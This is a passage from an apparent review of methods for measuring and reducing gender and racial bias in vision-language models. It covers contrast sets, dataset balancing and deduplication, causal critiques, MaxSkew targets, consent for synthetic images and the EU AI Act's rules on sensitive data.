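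The main experiments used real FairFace portraits. A side test compared these with synthetic people made with an image editor. The model InternVL2 correctly answered 83.8% of a benchmark's questions about gender, where the right answer is often that one can't tell. Accuracy rose to 84.7% with synthetic cropped faces for both training the autoencoder and finding the neurons, and to 86.7% with FairFace for both. It was 86.5% with FairFace for training the autoencoder and the synthetic faces only for finding the neurons.

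So synthetic faces seem adequate for locating a gender signal in features learned from real photographs, but less useful for learning the features themselves. The gap could also come from the two sets differing in size or variety. For CLIP's image encoder, the method has the familiar trade-off between bias and accuracy. At the usual 60% blend, MaxSkew for gender on FairFace fell from 0.188 to 0.142, and accuracy on ten easy ImageNet categories fell from 99.5% to 97.5%. Using the corrected vector alone lowered MaxSkew to 0.106 but reduced accuracy to 59.1%.

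The last method changes the model's internal representation of a photograph while the model is answering, instead of making counterfactual images. In *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) train simple classifiers on labelled portraits to find the direction in which the representations of men and women differ. To answer a question about a man, the model processes his photograph twice, once as it is and once with the representation shifted towards "woman". For each word, the method finds the layer of the language model where the two versions' predictions differ most and combines the predictions there, giving more weight to the more confident one.

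Xiao and colleagues report average reductions of 61% in gender bias about occupations on one benchmark and 48% in racial stereotyping on another, with little loss of general ability. The model needs no retraining, but every answer takes extra computation, and more for race than for gender because each additional group needs its own shifted version.

Shifting the representation has the same weakness as editing a photograph. If the women in the training portraits wear more makeup or smile more often, the direction from "man" to "woman" will include makeup and smiles. These extra changes are much harder to check for in a list of numbers than in an edited photograph, where a person can see that the tie has disappeared.

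## When balancing a dataset can and cannot work

Resampling takes far fewer resources than generating contrast sets. Because it doesn't use an image editor, it can't add makeup or beards or leave traces of generation. If dropping and repeating photographs could break the link between gender and everything else in the picture, there would be little reason to train on generated images of people.

### Balanced objects, unbalanced combinations

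Hirota and colleagues (2024) argue that resampling balances only what somebody has labelled. It picks a content label and a gender at random, then draws a photograph that has both. It can't balance unlabelled features, such as colour or how far people stand from the objects around them.

Combinations cause trouble even when every object has a label. Take an invented collection of 100 men and 100 women.

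| | Dog and pizza | Dog only | Pizza only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Women | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Dogs appear with 50 men and 50 women, and so do pizzas. The association bias is zero for both objects, so resampling by object has nothing to correct. But the two objects together predict gender exactly, because every image with both or neither shows a man, and every image with only one shows a woman. A model could also use this rule in reverse and report a dog whenever it detects a man with a pizza.

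Resampling by pairs wouldn't help here, since the collection has no photograph of a man with only a dog. It would help to inpaint each of the 200 scenes twice, once with a man and once with a woman. Each of the four combinations would then have 50 men and 50 women, and any other feature of the scenes, labelled or not, would appear equally often with men and women, as long as the inpainting doesn't change the dog or the pizza.

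In real collections, the number of combinations quickly exceeds the number of photographs. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022) uses 52 kinds of object in COCO, which can form 1,326 pairs and 22,100 triples, but there are only 18,177 training photographs. The paper also reports that a combination can be skewed towards one gender when each of its parts is skewed towards the other. In imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled by activity and place, pictures of people unloading things are mostly of men, and so are pictures taken indoors, but pictures of people unloading things indoors are mostly of women, often with laundry or dishes.

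To test whether a neural network would exploit such patterns, Zhao and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits into two groups and turned some of the corner pixels white. Each white pixel was equally common in both groups. But 80% of the images with one particular pair of white pixels belonged to the same group, as did 94% of those with all three white pixels. In the trained network's predictions, these shares rose to 92% and 100%. Measuring one pixel at a time showed no amplification.

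Their evidence from photographs is weaker. They repeated COCO images until each object was about equally common for men and women, trained a model, and compared the skew in its predictions with the skew in its training data. The average change was 5.5 points for single objects and 21.9 points with combinations included, which they report as bias amplification. But these averages ignore the direction of the change. With signs kept, the second figure is −16.3, so almost nine-tenths of the total change went against the skew in the training data. Rare combinations probably explain much of this. If a combination occurs in two training photographs and both show men, its skew is already at the maximum and can only fall. The COCO figures therefore don't show how much networks learn from combinations, although the results with digits show that they can.

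Hirota and colleagues directly compared resampling with their generated scenes. The table gives accuracy at listing the objects in real COCO photographs, on a 100-point scale, and leakage, the measure of gender information defined earlier.

| Training | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, leakage | Swin-T, accuracy | Swin-T, leakage | ConvNeXt-B, accuracy | ConvNeXt-B, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
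| Original photographs | 66.4 | 13.4 | 72.8 | 14.3 | 76.3 | 18.2 |
| Repeating photographs | 62.6 | 9.7 | 69.9 | 10.5 | 73.5 | 13.7 |
| Dropping photographs | 58.3 | 12.2 | 64.4 | 11.6 | 66.3 | 18.2 |
| Generated scenes only | 66.0 | 7.5 | 71.9 | 8.4 | 75.5 | 8.2 |
| Adversarial training | 63.3 | 3.3 | 67.8 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 4.7 |

Both kinds of resampling did worse than the generated scenes on accuracy and on leakage. This fits the argument about unlabelled features but isn't a clean test of it, because the datasets also differ in size. Dropping photographs leaves less training data, whereas the generated set has two images of every scene. Adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict gender from the model's internal features and the model is trained to prevent this, had the lowest leakage. It also lowered accuracy by three to seven points, probably because it removed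 information about objects as well.

### Balancing the data that CLIP learns from

The obvious response to Hirota and colleagues is to label more things and balance them all. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried this at the scale of CLIP's training. They trained more than 150 models, most of them on 1 billion image-text pairs from WebLI, Google's collection of web images.

Their balancing algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching or M4, gives every pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which is the chance of keeping it. Let sₖ be 1 if the pair shows group k and 0 otherwise, let πₖ be that group's target share, and let yᵣ be 1 if the pair has label r, such as "nurse". M4 looks for weights that satisfy

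|E[ q (sₖ − πₖ) ]| ≤ ε_R for every group k

|E[ q (sₖ − πₖ) yᵣ ]| ≤ ε_D for every group k and label r

where E is the average over the dataset and the two ε are small tolerances. With a target of one half, a picture of a woman adds 0.5q to the sum for women and any other picture subtracts 0.5q. The sum is zero only if half of the pictures that remain show women. The second condition demands the same among the nurses, the pilots and so on.

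Many sets of weights may satisfy these conditions, and M4 selects the one that weights the pairs most evenly. If the conditions conflict, it allows some violations but penalizes them. It processes one pair at a time, so it can handle web-scale data. In these experiments, it kept about 90% of the pairs. The gender and occupation labels came from an image classifier and the caption text, and M4 removed the correlations within and between these two sources.

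One version of the data balanced gender against occupations only. Another also balanced it against about 40 proxies, objects such as briefcases and helmets that might indirectly link a gender to a job. A language model suggested the proxies.

The researchers then measured both kinds of bias in the trained models. For representation bias, they showed a model 8,000 ImageNet pictures, few of which show people, and compared the probabilities it gave to "man" and "woman". Balancing reduced the gap and adding proxies tended to reduce it further, while training on more unbalanced data did little. For association bias, they measured how differently a model assigned occupations to pictures of men and of women. Balancing occupations alone reduced this bias too, but adding proxies made the result worse. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the extra conditions conflict with the original ones when M4 can't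 satisfy them all. Labelling more attributes therefore doesn't reliably solve the problem that Hirota and colleagues raised.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured the remaining biases in two larger models, each trained on 10 billion examples using SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different loss. They sampled one picture of a man and one of a woman and recorded which one the model matched to an occupation such as nurse. With balancing, the gap between how often the model chose each gender for the most skewed occupation fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points on FairFace, from 38.2 to 33.7 on UTKFace and from 28.4 to 20.5 on MIAP. On FairFace, the model still chose the favoured gender 65% of the time, down from 69%. The researchers conclude that balancing helps but is not enough to ensure fair behaviour in later use, and they recommend combining it with changes to the training method or the model's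 outputs.

Balancing also made the original CLIP models better at classifying images but worse at search, for a reason that has little to do with gender. M4 had discarded about a quarter of the images that an object detector labelled "adult", and dropping images of people at random had the same effect. ImageNet, the classification test, contains few people, so the models lost nothing there, but over 40% of the images in COCO, the search test, have captions that mention people. With SigLIP and better-filtered data, the loss disappeared. ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO searches with a correct caption in the top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%, though gains this small might not recur in another training run.

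Google has since used the same balancing for a released family of models. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* that representation bias fell from 35.5% to 7.3% in one of the larger versions. The older model preferred "man" to "woman" for about 85% of random images, and a bias of 7.3% means a preference of about 57%. Tschannen and colleagues also added captioning and other tasks to the training and included text in many languages, so the balancing may not explain the whole drop. They don't report the link between gender and occupations, which was harder to weaken. In their other fairness test, which compared accuracy across income levels and regions, the new models did little or no better.

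### Deleting duplicates

Developers also prune web data to save money, and this can disturb whatever balance the data had. SemDeDup turns every image into a CLIP vector, clusters the vectors and finds near-duplicates within each cluster, such as several photographs of the same object from different angles. From each group of near-duplicates, it keeps only the image farthest from the cluster's centre. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained one CLIP model on all of LAION-400M, one on the half left after pruning with SemDeDup, and one on data pruned by their own method, also called FairDeDup.

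The FACET scores measure the gap between two groups in how often the model recognises a person's role, such as "nurse". MaxSkew covers the top 1,000 results on FairFace.

| Measure | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACET, gender gap, average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| FACET, gender gap, worst role | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| FACET, skin-tone gap, average | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
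| FACET, skin-tone gap, worst role | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| FairFace, MaxSkew, gender | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| FairFace, MaxSkew, race | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| FairFace, MaxSkew, age | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |

SemDeDup hardly affected ordinary accuracy, but it increased gender bias on every measure. These increases are small in absolute terms. If half of the portraits show men, the gender skew on FairFace corresponds to about 565 results for the larger group before pruning and 583 after. Results for the other attributes are mixed. Only one model was trained on each dataset, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The pruned models also trained for half as many steps, since each model made 16 passes through its data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that longer training on unbalanced data strengthens associations. The shorter training might therefore explain some of the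 reductions for race and age, but it is unlikely to have caused the rise for gender.

Pruning duplicates may remove a larger share of the photographs of women than of men. Sirotkin and colleagues found that real photographs of women are more similar to one another in a CLIP-type model's embeddings than those of men are, so a fixed threshold would count more of them as duplicates. In a small test consistent with this, Slyman and colleagues pruned the FACET photographs, and the share of people not labelled as men fell from 32.9% to 31.9%.

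FairDeDup changes only the rule for which duplicate to keep. It uses 110 descriptions that combine age, gender, skin tone and race. From each set of near-duplicates, it keeps the image that best fits the description least represented so far. It does this separately in each cluster, so that extra female nurses can't make up for missing female doctors. However, if male and female dancers end up in different clusters, it can't balance them against each other. The method uses CLIP to match images to descriptions, so CLIP's mistakes affect which images it keeps. On FairFace, it returned gender skew to about its level with the full data and reduced race skew, but increased age skew.

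Contrast sets consist of near-duplicates by design. If a developer adds one to a web collection and then runs SemDeDup to remove duplicates, the tool could delete either image from a pair showing a man and a woman cooking in the same kitchen, because its rule for which image to remove doesn't depend on gender. It would be safer to remove duplicates before adding the contrast set.

### When balancing removes a dependence

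Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, explain the successes and failures by asking what causes what. Let Y be the label that a model should predict, such as whether there is a skateboard, and let Z be a factor that should not matter, such as gender. Balancing gives every example the weight

w(y, z) = P(y) P(z) / P(y, z)

which makes Y and Z independent. Take the collection from the start, with skateboards in 100 of 1,000 photographs of men and 20 of 1,000 photographs of women. A man with a skateboard gets a weight of 0.06 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 0.6 and a woman with one gets 0.06 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 3, so each gender ends up with the equivalent of 60 skateboarders.

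Whether balancing the dataset is enough depends on how the images came about. In the table, arrows run from cause to effect, and U is a hidden cause that links Y and Z in the training data. "Content" is the part of the image that is relevant to the label, and "person" is the part that shows gender.

| Case | What causes what | Balancing Y against Z |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause only | Y ← U → Z, with Y → content and Z → person | Works |
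| Label given in response to the image | content → Y ← U → Z → person | Removes the reliance on Z but loses useful information |
| Another factor V | As in the top row, but V has links to both Y and Z and also shows in the image | Fails |
| Mixed feature | As in the top row, plus Y → feature ← Z | Fails |

Schrouff and colleagues tested the simplest case with handwritten digits. A network had to judge whether a digit was small or large, and in most of the training data the colour of the noise at the top of the image, red or blue, matched the answer. The network was right 94% of the time on images with the same colour pattern, but only 72% when colour was unrelated to the answer, and 38% for the worst combination of digit and colour. After training on balanced data, its accuracy was 88% overall and 84% for the worst combination.

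Both failures in the table match earlier examples. The unlabelled background colour linked to both skateboards and gender is an example of another factor V. When the researchers added a cross to the digits as V and balanced only the noise colour, accuracy fell from 77% to 65% once the cross stopped being informative. The dog and pizza example has a mixed feature. If the task is to find dogs, the presence of a pizza depends on the combination of the dog and the person's gender. In the digit version, where the noise colour was the mixed feature, accuracy fell from 90% to 67% despite the balancing, and the network misclassified every image of the worst combination.

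Balancing can also create a dependence that wasn't there before. This happens when the label records people's reactions to the image, as when they rate photographs. Suppose half of the photographs of each gender are sharp and half are blurred, and raters call some of them "professional" as follows.

| | Sharp | Blurred | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Women | 40% | 20% | 30% |

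Balancing raises the share of "professional" photographs to 50% for women and lowers it to 50% for men. But two-thirds of the women the raters called professional had sharp photographs, and balancing gives those photographs more weight. Sharpness was a legitimate clue with no link to gender before balancing, but in the balanced data 55% of the women's photographs are sharp, compared with only 45% of the men's.

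The harm appears when someone applies another correction to the balanced data. Schrouff and colleagues used a penalty that pushes a model's outputs to be independent of Z. In a test of predicting whether readers found Amazon reviews helpful, the penalty worked on the original data. On balanced data, a moderate penalty made the model less stable, because the useful features now depended on Z and the penalty suppressed them. The same kind of penalty helped with the mixed feature but made matters worse with the added cross.

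They also say that balancing alone greatly reduces accuracy on the reviews, to 57% from 66%. This comparison is unfair to balancing, because the model that scored 66% was tested on data where the misleading clue still worked. When the clue gave no information, the balanced model was slightly more accurate (58% against 56%) and did much better on the worst group (40% against 9%).

Nobody knows the causal diagram for real photographs with certainty. Schrouff and colleagues tried to infer it from training results on CelebA, where about half of the women and 7% of the men have blond hair. Balancing raised accuracy for the worst group from 31% to 67%, still well below the average of 84%. Using the penalty on the original data instead lowered worst-group accuracy to 15%. They take this pattern as a sign of another hidden factor, but the 15% figure varied so much between runs that the diagnosis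 is tentative.

### What contrast sets avoid

A perfect contrast set makes gender independent of the whole scene at once, so other factors and mixed features in the scene are no longer a problem. Nothing has to be dropped to satisfy the conditions, so they don't compete as they did in M4. This also avoids reducing the number of people in the data, which made the balanced CLIP models worse at search.

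Editing the images can reintroduce both failures. If a generator puts ties on men in offices but not on women in offices or men in kitchens, the tie is a new mixed feature. In a dataset that mixes real and generated images, the traces of generation are another factor linked to gender. Copying the original rating to both versions of a photograph makes the rating independent of gender, but asking people to rate the new images could reintroduce their prejudices.

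### Can a small set undo what pretraining taught?

Contrast sets are also tiny compared with the pretraining data of CLIP-type models. OpenAI trained CLIP on more than 2,000 times as many image-caption pairs as SocialCounterfactuals contains. Still, Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that although a fine-tuned model can inherit biases from its pretrained model, relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data can correct them, often with negligible loss of performance.

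Alabdulmohsin and colleagues split training into two stages, with balanced data in one and the original data in the other, and varied the length of each. Representation bias depended on which data came last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total amount of balanced data, whether that data came early or late. This difference may arise because a general preference for "man" over "woman" is easy to shift all at once, while links between gender and hundreds of occupations have to weaken one by one. Because of these results, they recommend using balanced data from the start.

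The two findings can both be right. Wang and Russakovsky looked at bias on the task that the fine-tuning data was for, while people use a CLIP-type model for any query they can type, and a small dataset doesn't cover most of those queries. A contrast set of people at work also has a higher proportion of pairs about occupations than ordinary web data does. The results for SocialCounterfactuals fall in between, since fine-tuning reduced CLIP's skew on real photographs, but by less than on generated images.

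If a model's representation bias depends on the last data it was trained on, further training can undo a correction as quickly as it was made. A company that fine-tunes a corrected model on its own unbalanced photographs may bring back the preference for "man" within a small fraction of the original training time. This is a reason to train on the contrast set last or, as Basu and colleagues did, to let the later photographs change only the model's final layer.

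## What balance between labelled groups leaves uncorrected

If an editor could turn the woman at the stove into a man without altering anything else in the kitchen, the contrast set would have none of the editing faults described earlier. Somebody would still have to choose which groups to show, what counts as part of a person's gender and whose kitchens to include. The woman in the original photograph might also have objected to the edit.

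### People outside the categories

Most contrast sets that vary gender show each scene with a man and with a woman. Smith and colleagues hoped that "masculine" and "feminine" would be less rigid instructions than "man" and "woman", but the edits were often unusable, so they had to use the narrower words. A better image editor alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because GenSynth's filter accepts an edited crop only if more than half of its nearest neighbours have the intended gender. An androgynous person with 25 male and 25 female neighbours would be rejected whichever gender was intended. Labelling has the same effect on real photographs, since an image whose captions all call someone "a person" gets no gender label and is excluded.

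Adding a third version labelled "non-binary" would be a doubtful fix, because non-binary people have no common appearance and a generator can only draw whatever look its training captions associated with the word. Asking people directly is more reliable. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a dataset of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people who agreed to take part and reported their own pronouns, which fall into six categories. A tester without such data could keep the photograph the same and compare what a generative model writes when the prompt refers to the person as "they", "she" or "he".

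Racial categories vary between datasets. Howard and colleagues used six races, FairFace has seven and Chen and colleagues used five, while FHIBE records 20 regions of ancestry. Finer categories merge fewer distinct groups but leave fewer photographs of each. FHIBE has 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images each. If a model's true accuracy on one of these groups were 50%, a score from nine independent images would have a standard error of 17 percentage points. A generator can produce any number of images for every combination, but they help only if they accurately depict people in that group.

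Disability, religion and body type have had far less attention than gender and race. SocialCounterfactuals includes body build, but with the weak labels described earlier. Abdel Magid and colleagues varied body type at random, but their main results cover only race and gender. None of the seven methods compared earlier varies disability, and the existing tools would make it difficult. A wheelchair is an object, so the object score that Hirota and colleagues used would penalise an edit for adding one, and an edit limited to bare skin can't add one. Adding a wheelchair would also mean changing the person's pose, which might disrupt the activity shown, such as cooking at a stove. Many disabilities don't show in a photograph. Religion presents a similar problem because its visible signs are often clothes, such as headscarves and turbans, which several methods deliberately keep fixed.

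### Can a picture change gender alone?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that gender and race are hard to separate from the things that go with them, just as a headscarf is both a piece of clothing and a sign of religion. They criticise the use of causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap vanished within departments, because women had applied more often to the departments that were harder to get into. The usual diagram has one arrow from sex to admission, which represents discrimination, and another path through the choice of department. To test for discrimination, an analyst holds the department fixed and checks whether sex still affects admission.

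Their objection has five steps:

1. Holding the department fixed makes sense only if each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that someone could alter without disturbing the rest. This assumption is called modularity.
2. The diagram therefore assumes a trait, "sex-on-its-own", that would keep its meaning and its other effects even if men and women chose the same departments.
3. No such trait exists, because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a given society. Belief in the pope's infallibility, for example, is arguably part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so it makes little sense to call it an effect of Catholicism. In the same way, the idea that mathematics is for men is part of what being a man currently means.
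4. These social meanings are what make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but earlobes have no wider social significance.
5. A test that removes the social meanings therefore can't settle whether a practice is discriminatory, since it has removed what discrimination acts on.

A dataset in which men and women are nurses equally often, in the same clothes and poses, depicts a society where gender means something different than it does in ours. This appears to count against contrast sets. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that using counterfactuals in fairness research might require an incoherent theory of what social categories such as race are.

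However, step 5 does not follow from the earlier steps alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a person can be Catholic and never go to Mass, and that a researcher could describe such a person to an employer and observe the response. But they claim that Catholicism itself would change if everyone stopped going. Editing one photograph of a nurse does not change society. The model being tested has already learned from a world where most nurses are women, and it applies those associations to the edited picture.

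Weinberger (2023) develops this reply in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. In a well-known experiment, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar CVs with stereotypically Black or White names and compared callback rates. They changed a signal of race rather than anyone's race, replacing the name an applicant would probably have if Black with one the applicant would probably have if White. This is compatible with race being a social construct. The value of an authentic painting is also a social construct, and a researcher can still test its effect on price by telling buyers that the painting is a forgery.

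A vision-language model receives only pixels and text, so it can respond to gender only through signals in them. A contrast set therefore relies on the assumption that the edit changes features viewers use to recognise gender and leaves the other relevant features alone, which is weaker than assuming that the edit isolates gender as a separate trait. Researchers can check whether the edit changes perceived gender by asking people to label the edited images. Bertrand and Mullainathan surveyed people about the names for the same purpose, and left out some, such as Maurice and Jerome, that were disproportionately African-American but that respondents didn't perceive that way.

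The second part is harder, because someone has to decide which features belong to the signal. Weinberger argues that the signal should change to what it would be if the person belonged to the other group. A male lawyer's suit might then have to become a woman's suit, and his hair longer. Sirotkin and colleagues kept clothes and hair fixed, which gives a cleaner comparison but produces images of men in dresses, which will be rare in the model's training data. A single edit may not be able to keep everything else the same and also show a realistic member of the other group.

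In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) raise the same objection to studies of perceived race. A prosecutor who sees a defendant as Black may also form beliefs about the defendant's income or criminal record. The researcher should let those beliefs differ between the two cases being compared if they are part of perceiving race, but hold them fixed if they are a separate influence. This choice depends on a theory of what race is and a view of what fair treatment requires, so it can't be settled statistically. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann state that they don't consider tests of discrimination impossible.

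A tester can safely report that a model recommended a lower salary when only the face in a photograph was changed. Calling that difference the model's racial bias is a larger claim, because a model that ignores faces might still penalise headscarves or Afro hairstyles, which a face-only edit would miss. Testers could measure how much each change matters by making several versions of each photograph, first changing only the face, then the face and hair, and then the clothes as well. Niccoli and colleagues do part of this by varying clothes separately.

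### How many nurses should be women?

A MaxSkew score also depends on the target distribution. In a hypothetical example, a search for "a photo of a nurse" returns 20 gendered images, and 85% of nurses in some country are women.

| Search results | MaxSkew@20, target 50% women | MaxSkew@20, target 85% women |
|---|---|---|
| 17 women, 3 men | 0.53, too many women | 0 |
| 14 women, 6 men | 0.34, too many women | 0.69, too many men |
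| 10 women, 10 men | 0 | 1.20, too many men |

In the middle row, women have 70% of the results. Their skew is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 when measured against equal shares. When the standard is the workforce, which is 15% men, men have the largest skew, at ln(0.3/0.15) = 0.69. The same results therefore show too many women relative to equal shares but too many men relative to the workforce, and the second skew is about twice as large.

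The maximum score also depends on the target. It is 0.69 when the target is equal shares for two groups, but with a target of 15% men, a page showing only men would score ln(1/0.15), or 1.90. An average over many occupations with workforce targets can therefore depend heavily on the few where a rare group is over-represented.

Smith and colleagues justify equal shares by choosing activities such as dancing, skateboarding and laughing, where they see no strong reason to expect one gender. They make an exception for contexts such as pregnancy, where an even split might not be wanted. Equal shares are reasonable for skateboarding, but for nurses the choice may depend on how the pictures will be used. Someone choosing them for a school careers display may want equal numbers, whereas someone illustrating a report on the current workforce may want 17 women out of 20. Matching the workforce also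 means treating today's division of jobs as correct, and the target depends on the country, the year and how the statistics define the job, as the example of cleaners showed.

The same standard of equal shares can give a racial group different targets, depending on the list of categories. SocialCounterfactuals uses six races, so the target for Asian people is one sixth, or 17%. FairFace uses seven groups and divides Asian people into East Asian and Southeast Asian, so their combined target is two sevenths, or 29%.

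Testers can use a contrast set to check a model for gender preference without setting a target for the share of women on the results page. If there are 100 scenes of nurses, each with one version showing a woman and one showing a man, they can count how often the model ranks the woman's version higher. A model that does so in 80 scenes has a clear preference. A model with no consistent preference would do so in about 50, which doesn't imply that half of all nurses should be women.

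Workforce targets do not work well with contrast sets. On a contrast set, a ranker that ignores the person returns equal numbers of men and women, so it would score 1.20 against the hypothetical workforce target. Evaluators could avoid this by judging the model on its preference within pairs and treating the mix of men and women on the results page as a separate choice. The search engine company could then state its target openly, and users could object to it.

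### Captions and scenes that stay the same

The captions of edited photographs were originally written for the unedited ones. A program may replace "woman" with "person" but leave clues to gender such as "dress", which can create false evidence of bias. For example, if the query is "a person in a red dress" and the edited male version wears trousers, a good model should rank the woman higher, but MaxSkew counts that correct ranking towards the model's bias.

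Captioning models can pick up the wording as well. In the 2024 study of resampling, Hirota and colleagues tested how much better a classifier could guess gender from a model's captions than from human ones, with gendered words hidden in both. Training on generated scenes alone cut this excess from 2.2 to 0.3 for ClipCap, from 4.7 to 2.5 for BLIP-2 and from 4.7 to 0.5 for a third model. But a score of zero means only that the classifier can guess gender as well from human captions as from the model's. Human captions can reveal a lot about gender, as Garcia and colleagues found in a similar test. If people describe what men do and how women look, a model that copies this habit exactly could score zero.

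An edited dataset also keeps the geographic make-up of its original photographs. Xiang and colleagues cite estimates that 89.1% of COCO's images come from high-income economies, with 48.3% from North America and only 3.0% from Africa. If the scenes that passed GenSynth's filter have the same make-up, only about 120 of the 3,973 are African. Making more versions of each scene with people of different races wouldn't change this. A Black woman and a White man would appear equally often in the same mostly North American and European kitchens, and the test would provide little evidence of whether the model recognises someone cooking over a fire in a courtyard.

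Scenes generated from text have a similar limit. Abdel Magid and colleagues used a language model to supply the usual surroundings of each job, and its output depends on its training data. The chef in their example works in a professional kitchen, and a street vendor who cooks for a living may not appear at all, whatever the mix of people in the pictures. The scenes can also show only part of a job. If every image of a nurse shows someone comforting a patient, replacing half of the women with men won't teach the model that nurses also run wards.

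Some jobs also look different from one country to another. An English barrister may wear a wig and gown in court, while an American lawyer wears a suit. If all the lawyers in a contrast set wear suits in American offices, a model can treat every face alike and still fail to recognise the barrister. Changing the clothes to match each person's apparent origin would link race with dress and might rely on national stereotypes. The scenes have to come from more places. GeoBiaset draws its scenes from seven parts of the world, but it tests guesses about location, not occupation.

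### Consent, privacy and synthetic people

Hirota and colleagues replaced the whole person because they object to altering the appearance of photographed people who never agreed to it. Smith and colleagues, who did alter people in COCO, say synthetic editing can protect privacy by hiding who was in the photograph. Both arguments have some force, but neither method removes the need for consent. Hirota and colleagues still use a photograph of the person's surroundings, and bystanders who appear smaller in it remain visible. In GenSynth, a friend might recognise someone from the pose or the living room.

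Editing can also turn a photograph of someone into an image that person would find much worse. Smith and colleagues report that software flagged some of their edits of ordinary photographs of real people as not safe for work. The EU has since banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The ban on use applies only to people who set out to make such images, so it would not cover a research project that made one by accident. Companies that sell image editors, however, must include reasonable safeguards where such images are foreseeable.

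Generating people from text avoids editing any particular person's photograph, but the generator was trained on photographs of real people. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, warn that synthetic data can be a way around consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies that collected data deceptively delete both the data and the models trained on it. If a company instead trains its product on synthetic photographs made from the collected ones, investigators may struggle to trace the product back to the people in the originals.

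They also warn of "diversity-washing", which means answering criticism of a dataset's make-up with superficial diversity. In their first example, one of them used commercial software to generate faces for a facial recognition test. With race set to random, the software produced about equal numbers of men and women, but most of the faces were White. It had no options for Asian people, Middle Eastern people or Black women. Their second example is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, which has 100,000 synthetic people based on 511 scans of real faces, or nearly 200 per scan. Only 30 scans were of Black men, and several other groups had fewer.

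The first fault is less likely in a contrast set, because its makers specify every group and can count the results. The second is more relevant, because a set can contain as many Black women as White men and still show far less variety than exists among real Black women. Sirotkin and colleagues measured greater similarity among generated people, which is consistent with this concern, though they compared people by gender and not by race. Dataset makers should therefore measure the variety within each group as well as its size.

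FHIBE shows what is required to use real people instead of synthetic ones. Its participants came from 81 countries and areas, and 44.7% of the images came from Africa. Participants agreed to the use of their photographs and can withdraw them later without losing their payment. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. Xiang and colleagues promise to replace withdrawn images where possible. They painted over bystanders with a generative model, so even this dataset contains some synthetic content, and they checked every image by hand.

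FHIBE isn't a contrast set, because its participants differ in their surroundings, clothes and poses as well as in ancestry and pronouns. A difference in a model's scores could come from any of these. FHIBE is also an evaluation set, and its 10,318 images would be very few for training. Researchers could combine the two approaches by asking participants for permission to edit their photographs, which would give matched scenes, self-reported identities and consent.

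### What EU law says about synthetic data

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally dealt with sensitive data and bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced it with Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The new article concerns what EU law calls special categories of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion and health, but not gender. It therefore matters more for a test of racial bias than for most of the gender tests described here.

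Article 4a allows providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some hiring tools, to use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. One condition is that other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", could not be used effectively instead, and the provider must record why. The same permission and conditions apply to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, which would include a photo search engine. The article doesn't require these additional companies to check for bias.

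A developer with a good contrast set may therefore have to try it before collecting data on people's actual ethnic origins. A developer who can show that the synthetic images hide the problem has a reason to use real data. Sirotkin and colleagues found such a failure for gender, where a model's gap between men and women on real photographs almost vanished on SocialCounterfactuals. A similar result for race would be a strong argument under Article 4a for using real data.

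The case for real data may be strongest for disability, because none of the contrast sets reviewed here varies it. The European Disability Forum (2026) warns that biased AI can harm disabled people. The developer of a system that assesses video interviews, for instance, could reasonably argue that no available synthetic set shows whether the system treats disabled applicants fairly.

Article 4a doesn't define synthetic data, so the status of edited photographs is unclear. An image of a wholly generated person may not be anyone's personal data, but a COCO photograph with a new face may still identify the original person through the body and surroundings, even if it is called synthetic.

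The conditions also require a developer to keep real data from anyone else and to delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Data used under these conditions therefore can't become a public benchmark that outsiders use to test later models. FHIBE can serve as one because its participants agreed to publication, and so can a contrast set that contains no personal data.
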